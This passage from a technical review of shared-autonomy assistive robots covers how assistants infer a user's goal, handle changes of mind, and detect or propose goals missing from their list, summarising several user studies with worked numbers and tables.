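The outer inequalities hold because each assistant responds in the best way to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. An assistant that misses deliberate signals therefore does no worse than if the person had sent none, but one that sees signals where there are none can do worse than a literal assistant would with the same person.

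For example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes the person isn't trying to teach it. Such a person would take each route half the time if the grass were allowed, and would always take the pavement if it were forbidden, so the robot raises its belief that the grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. A pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If the grass is allowed and the person isn't teaching, the pragmatic robot reaches this wrong conclusion half the time.

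Milli and Dragan tested the result on routes that 60 people took across grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some people earned points only for their own route, while the others also earned points for how well someone else did after learning from it. A robot then had to infer from each route which colours were safe. The pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. It was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were teaching, but that difference wasn't significant.

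One reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching group behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. In simulations, mixing the two models in this proportion lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points and hardly changed the literal robot's. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also differ from the pedagogic model in other ways.

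A model that predicts a person's actions better won't necessarily infer their goals better. Milli and Dragan constructed an example with nine recorded actions and two models, A and B. The actions are four times as likely under A as under B, yet B gives the nine true goals a higher joint probability (0.148 against 0.125). A better predicts an action that reveals the goal under either model, so its advantage doesn't improve the inference. B does better on the one action that fits both goals. Designers should therefore judge a likelihood model by how well it recovers goals from recorded inputs, rather than by how well it predicts the inputs.

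### Changing goals partway

Most assistants assume that the goal stays the same throughout the task. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, examined what happens when it doesn't. They treated the assistant as a machine that the person has to control, which meant that they needed no model of the person. With hindsight optimization, the machine's internal state is a running total of evidence for each goal:

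evidence(g) = previous evidence(g) + log P(input | state, g)

Engineers call a running total like this an integrator. If the input stays the same, the total grows without limit. A person who changes goals has to cancel everything they have added so far, so switching takes effort in proportion to what they put into the old goal. As a result, an assistant becomes harder to redirect the longer it has been right.

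Aronson and Short suggest giving old evidence less weight by multiplying the previous total by a number k between 0 and 1 at each step. The table applies this to the two-cup example after the person has steered towards one cup for a long time.

| k | Typical belief in that cup | Average inputs to return to even odds after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | approaches 1 | as many as the person made before |
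| 0.95 | 0.999 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.967 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.845 | 3 |

With k at 0.9, redirecting the assistant takes about seven inputs, however long the person had pursued the first cup. With k at 0.8 it takes only three, but the assistant's confidence would then be below a 0.9 threshold more often than not. Allowing for changes of mind involves the same compromise in Jain and Argall's method. Aronson and Short left user tests to later work.

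Their analysis also shows how a list of goals can limit where the arm can go. Suppose the assistant uses the person's inputs only to update its belief, and moves the arm by itself. In open space, the arm then ends up inside the smallest convex region containing all the listed goals, whatever the person does. With two cups, this region is the straight line between them. The person can stop the arm anywhere on that line by balancing left and right inputs, but can't hold it at the bottle beyond the left cup. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. Blending executes part of the person's own command, which lets them move the arm off the line.

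### Noticing that no listed goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use β to detect a missing goal. Designers usually fix β in advance, but this robot estimates a separate value for each goal from the person's path so far:

β(g) = (time steps × dimensions of control) / (2 × detour for g)

The detour is the same as in Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor. A high β means the goal g explains the path well. The robot finds the most likely goal and leaves the person a share of control equal to 1/β, or full control if β is below 1.

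Suppose a person has steered in three dimensions for 20 time steps, so the numerator is 60. If the path is a detour of 6 units for the left cup, β is 5 and the robot takes 80% of the control. If the person wants something else and the detours are 40 units for the left cup and 60 for the right, β is 0.75 for the left and 0.5 for the right, and the person keeps full control. An assistant with β fixed at 1 would favour the left cup over the right by a factor of exp(20), or about 500 million. When the researchers steered towards an unlisted goal, the belief in one of the listed goals likewise quickly approached 1, while β stayed low for all of them.

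Eleven people then used the keyboard to steer a simulated arm. When the goal was on the list, the new method worked about as well as blending, and both took much less effort than steering without assistance. When the researchers left the goal off the list, people made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the new method than with blending. They did about as well with the new method as without assistance. In a pouring task, blending moved the arm smoothly to the wrong place, where the person couldn't pour, but still scored well on one measure of efficiency.

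If β is low for every goal, the robot can ask for demonstrations. After five demonstrations, it learned the missing task and could help with it. Until then, it returned control when the person's goal wasn't on its list. This prevents harm, but people didn't experience it as help, and they rated the robot poorly on these goals, as they did the other methods.

This test has two weaknesses. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator's inputs may look like an attempt at something new, so the robot might withdraw its help from the people who need it most. Jain found that the usual value of β differs between users, so comparing β with each person's own usual value might reduce these false alarms. The test also can't detect a missing goal that resembles a listed one. A person who wants the bottle beyond the left cup steers just like someone who wants the cup, so β stays high until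 the hand has passed the cup.

Jonnavittula and Losey's method measures how familiar a person's movement is, rather than how well it fits a goal. Their robot has no list of goals and learns from the person's earlier movements. One neural network recognises which earlier task the current movement resembles, and another reproduces what the person did in that task. A third network, trained to distinguish real recordings of the earlier movements from distorted copies, rates how familiar the current movement is. The less familiar it is, the more control the robot returns to the person.

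Ten people found this about as easy to use as Bayesian assistance when the goals were known in advance. After six repetitions of two new tasks, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer, they also needed to steer less than they did without help. In simulations, a robot that had learned only the drawer task did not make reaching for a can any harder. The method suits people who do the same things every day, but it can't help with a task the first time they do it.

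### Building the list during the task

An assistant can keep adding goals that make sense in the situation, instead of noticing that one is missing. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied how people do this when they watch someone spell a word by stacking lettered blocks. The blocks in each puzzle could spell between 145 and 807 words. The researchers' program proposes words that complete what is already on the table, then drops those that would make the latest moves irrational. If someone puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is a good guess until they put "t" on top of the "p" they would need next.

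In an experiment with 100 people, this program matched their guesses better than a method that proposed words without checking them or one that calculated the probability of every possible word. It matched them best when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. After a deceptive opening, both the program and the participants held on to wrong guesses such as "atom". An assistant that builds its own list of goals can still leave out the true one, especially if the person's first actions suggest a different goal.

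Assistive robots now use language models to propose actions. In *CASPER*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) built a mobile robot that watches through its camera while a person steers it. A vision-language model lists plausible actions, such as pouring pasta into a pan, and several copies of the model each pick the one that best fits the person's recent steering. The robot uses their level of agreement as a measure of confidence and announces its guess only if enough copies pick the same action. If the person confirms the guess, the robot carries out the whole action alone.

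Thirteen people without disabilities used it for three tasks, each with several steps. The table gives the averages.

| Control | Tasks completed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76.4% | 256.0 |
| Assistant that picks the nearest object | 40.3% | 248.0 |
| Assistant with a Bayesian belief based on distance | 45.0% | 253.1 |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 |

Both older methods were worse than no assistance. They could choose from all the objects, but they chose targets by position alone and couldn't tell which combinations made sense. In tests on recorded movements, they often predicted that the person wanted to pour the pasta into a nearby box of sweetener. Liu and colleagues also found that the agreement check reduced false predictions, and that watching longer improved accuracy up to about 100 time steps.

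In Fu and colleagues' approach, the robot never takes over completely. They treat the goal set as a collection of particles, as in sequential inverse plan search, but use a language model to replace the particles as the task goes on. The model receives a description of the scene and a list of goals the person has already completed or rejected. Once the oven is open, for example, the model may propose putting food in it.

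Parallel calls to the model produce many proposals, and the program groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches 0.95, where

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals)

With 40 proposals, for instance, at most two may be one-offs, which the program discards. Each remaining goal starts with a probability proportional to how often the model proposed it.

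The robot then compares the person's joystick input with the movement that would help with each goal. The likelihood rises with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and negative beyond that. Several precautions limit the damage from a wrong belief. The robot starts to help only when its belief in a goal exceeds 0.8, and its command then has a weight of 0.1, so the person can always override it. No belief can rise above 0.95. In the two-cup example, this cap would let four opposite inputs undo any lead. If the cosine is negative for every goal, the person gets full control and the language model uses the mismatch in its next proposals.

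These precautions would also work in the bottle example, where estimating β fails. The robot would help with the left cup at first, which does no harm because the bottle lies in the same direction. Once the hand had passed the left cup, both cups would be behind it, so the person's pushes would point away from every listed goal and the robot would stop helping.

Twelve people compared Fu and colleagues' system with steering alone, CASPER, and SAPS, which blends a person's commands with those of a general-purpose robot policy. In scenes where the robots had prepared skills or training, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with Fu and colleagues' system than with CASPER or SAPS, even though they told SAPS their goal out loud. In an unfamiliar scene, the system started with no skills, so people had to do the whole task themselves the first time. It then wrote its own code for helping,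 based on what they had done, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded. The success rate with SAPS was about 67%.

The system reduced the time people spent using the joystick compared with steering alone, but they did not finish sooner or succeed more often. Even so, 11 of the 12 people preferred it to the other three options, and the other preferred steering alone. Participants complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that SAPS often resisted them.

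CASPER thus beat unaided control in its developers' study but did badly in a study by its competitors. The studies used different robots, tasks and language models, so we can't tell from them whether light, continuous help is better than confirming a goal and then taking over. Fu and colleagues also labelled every object with a printed marker, which removed errors in recognising objects. An assistant also needs more than a good list of goals. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* points out that an assistant may recognise a task that the robot can't carry out. That is another reason the human corrections in Fu and colleagues' system matter.

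### Leaving the true goal out on purpose

Most studies of shared autonomy include the true goal in the list, so they can't show how much harm a missing goal does. Zurek and colleagues tested this directly, and so did Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, a study with 18 people. Their robot finds possible targets with a camera on its hand. In one task, they compared it with an assistant whose list covered only objects in a single plane, which left out the target. In another, new groceries kept arriving on the table. The camera-based system reduced people's burden in both tasks.

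A more decisive experiment would compare several assistants on the same arm: one that waits and commits, one that hedges, one that gives light help like Fu and colleagues' assistant, and one that proposes its guess and waits for consent. The researchers would test each with and without a check for poor fit. In perhaps one reach in five, they would remove the true goal from the list without telling the participant. The missing object should sometimes be just beyond a listed one, sometimes beside one, and sometimes far from everything else, because a check for poor fit should work well only in the last case. If an assistant proposes its own goals, the researchers would have to keep it from proposing the true one.

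The main measure would be how much more time and effort a reach takes than when people make the same reach alone. The researchers would also record how soon the person regains control and how often the check withdraws help even though the person's goal is on the list. Some participants should have tremor or use sip-and-puff devices, because these false alarms are most likely with noisy inputs.

Researchers also need to find out how often, in everyday use, people want something that is not on the assistant's list. In the two-cup example, an assistant that only watches and then commits stops being worthwhile when this happens in about 7% of reaches. One that hedges while it waits, and commits at four net inputs, stays worthwhile up to about 25%. A few weeks of recordings from people's homes would show whether the rate for a given list is above or below those figures.
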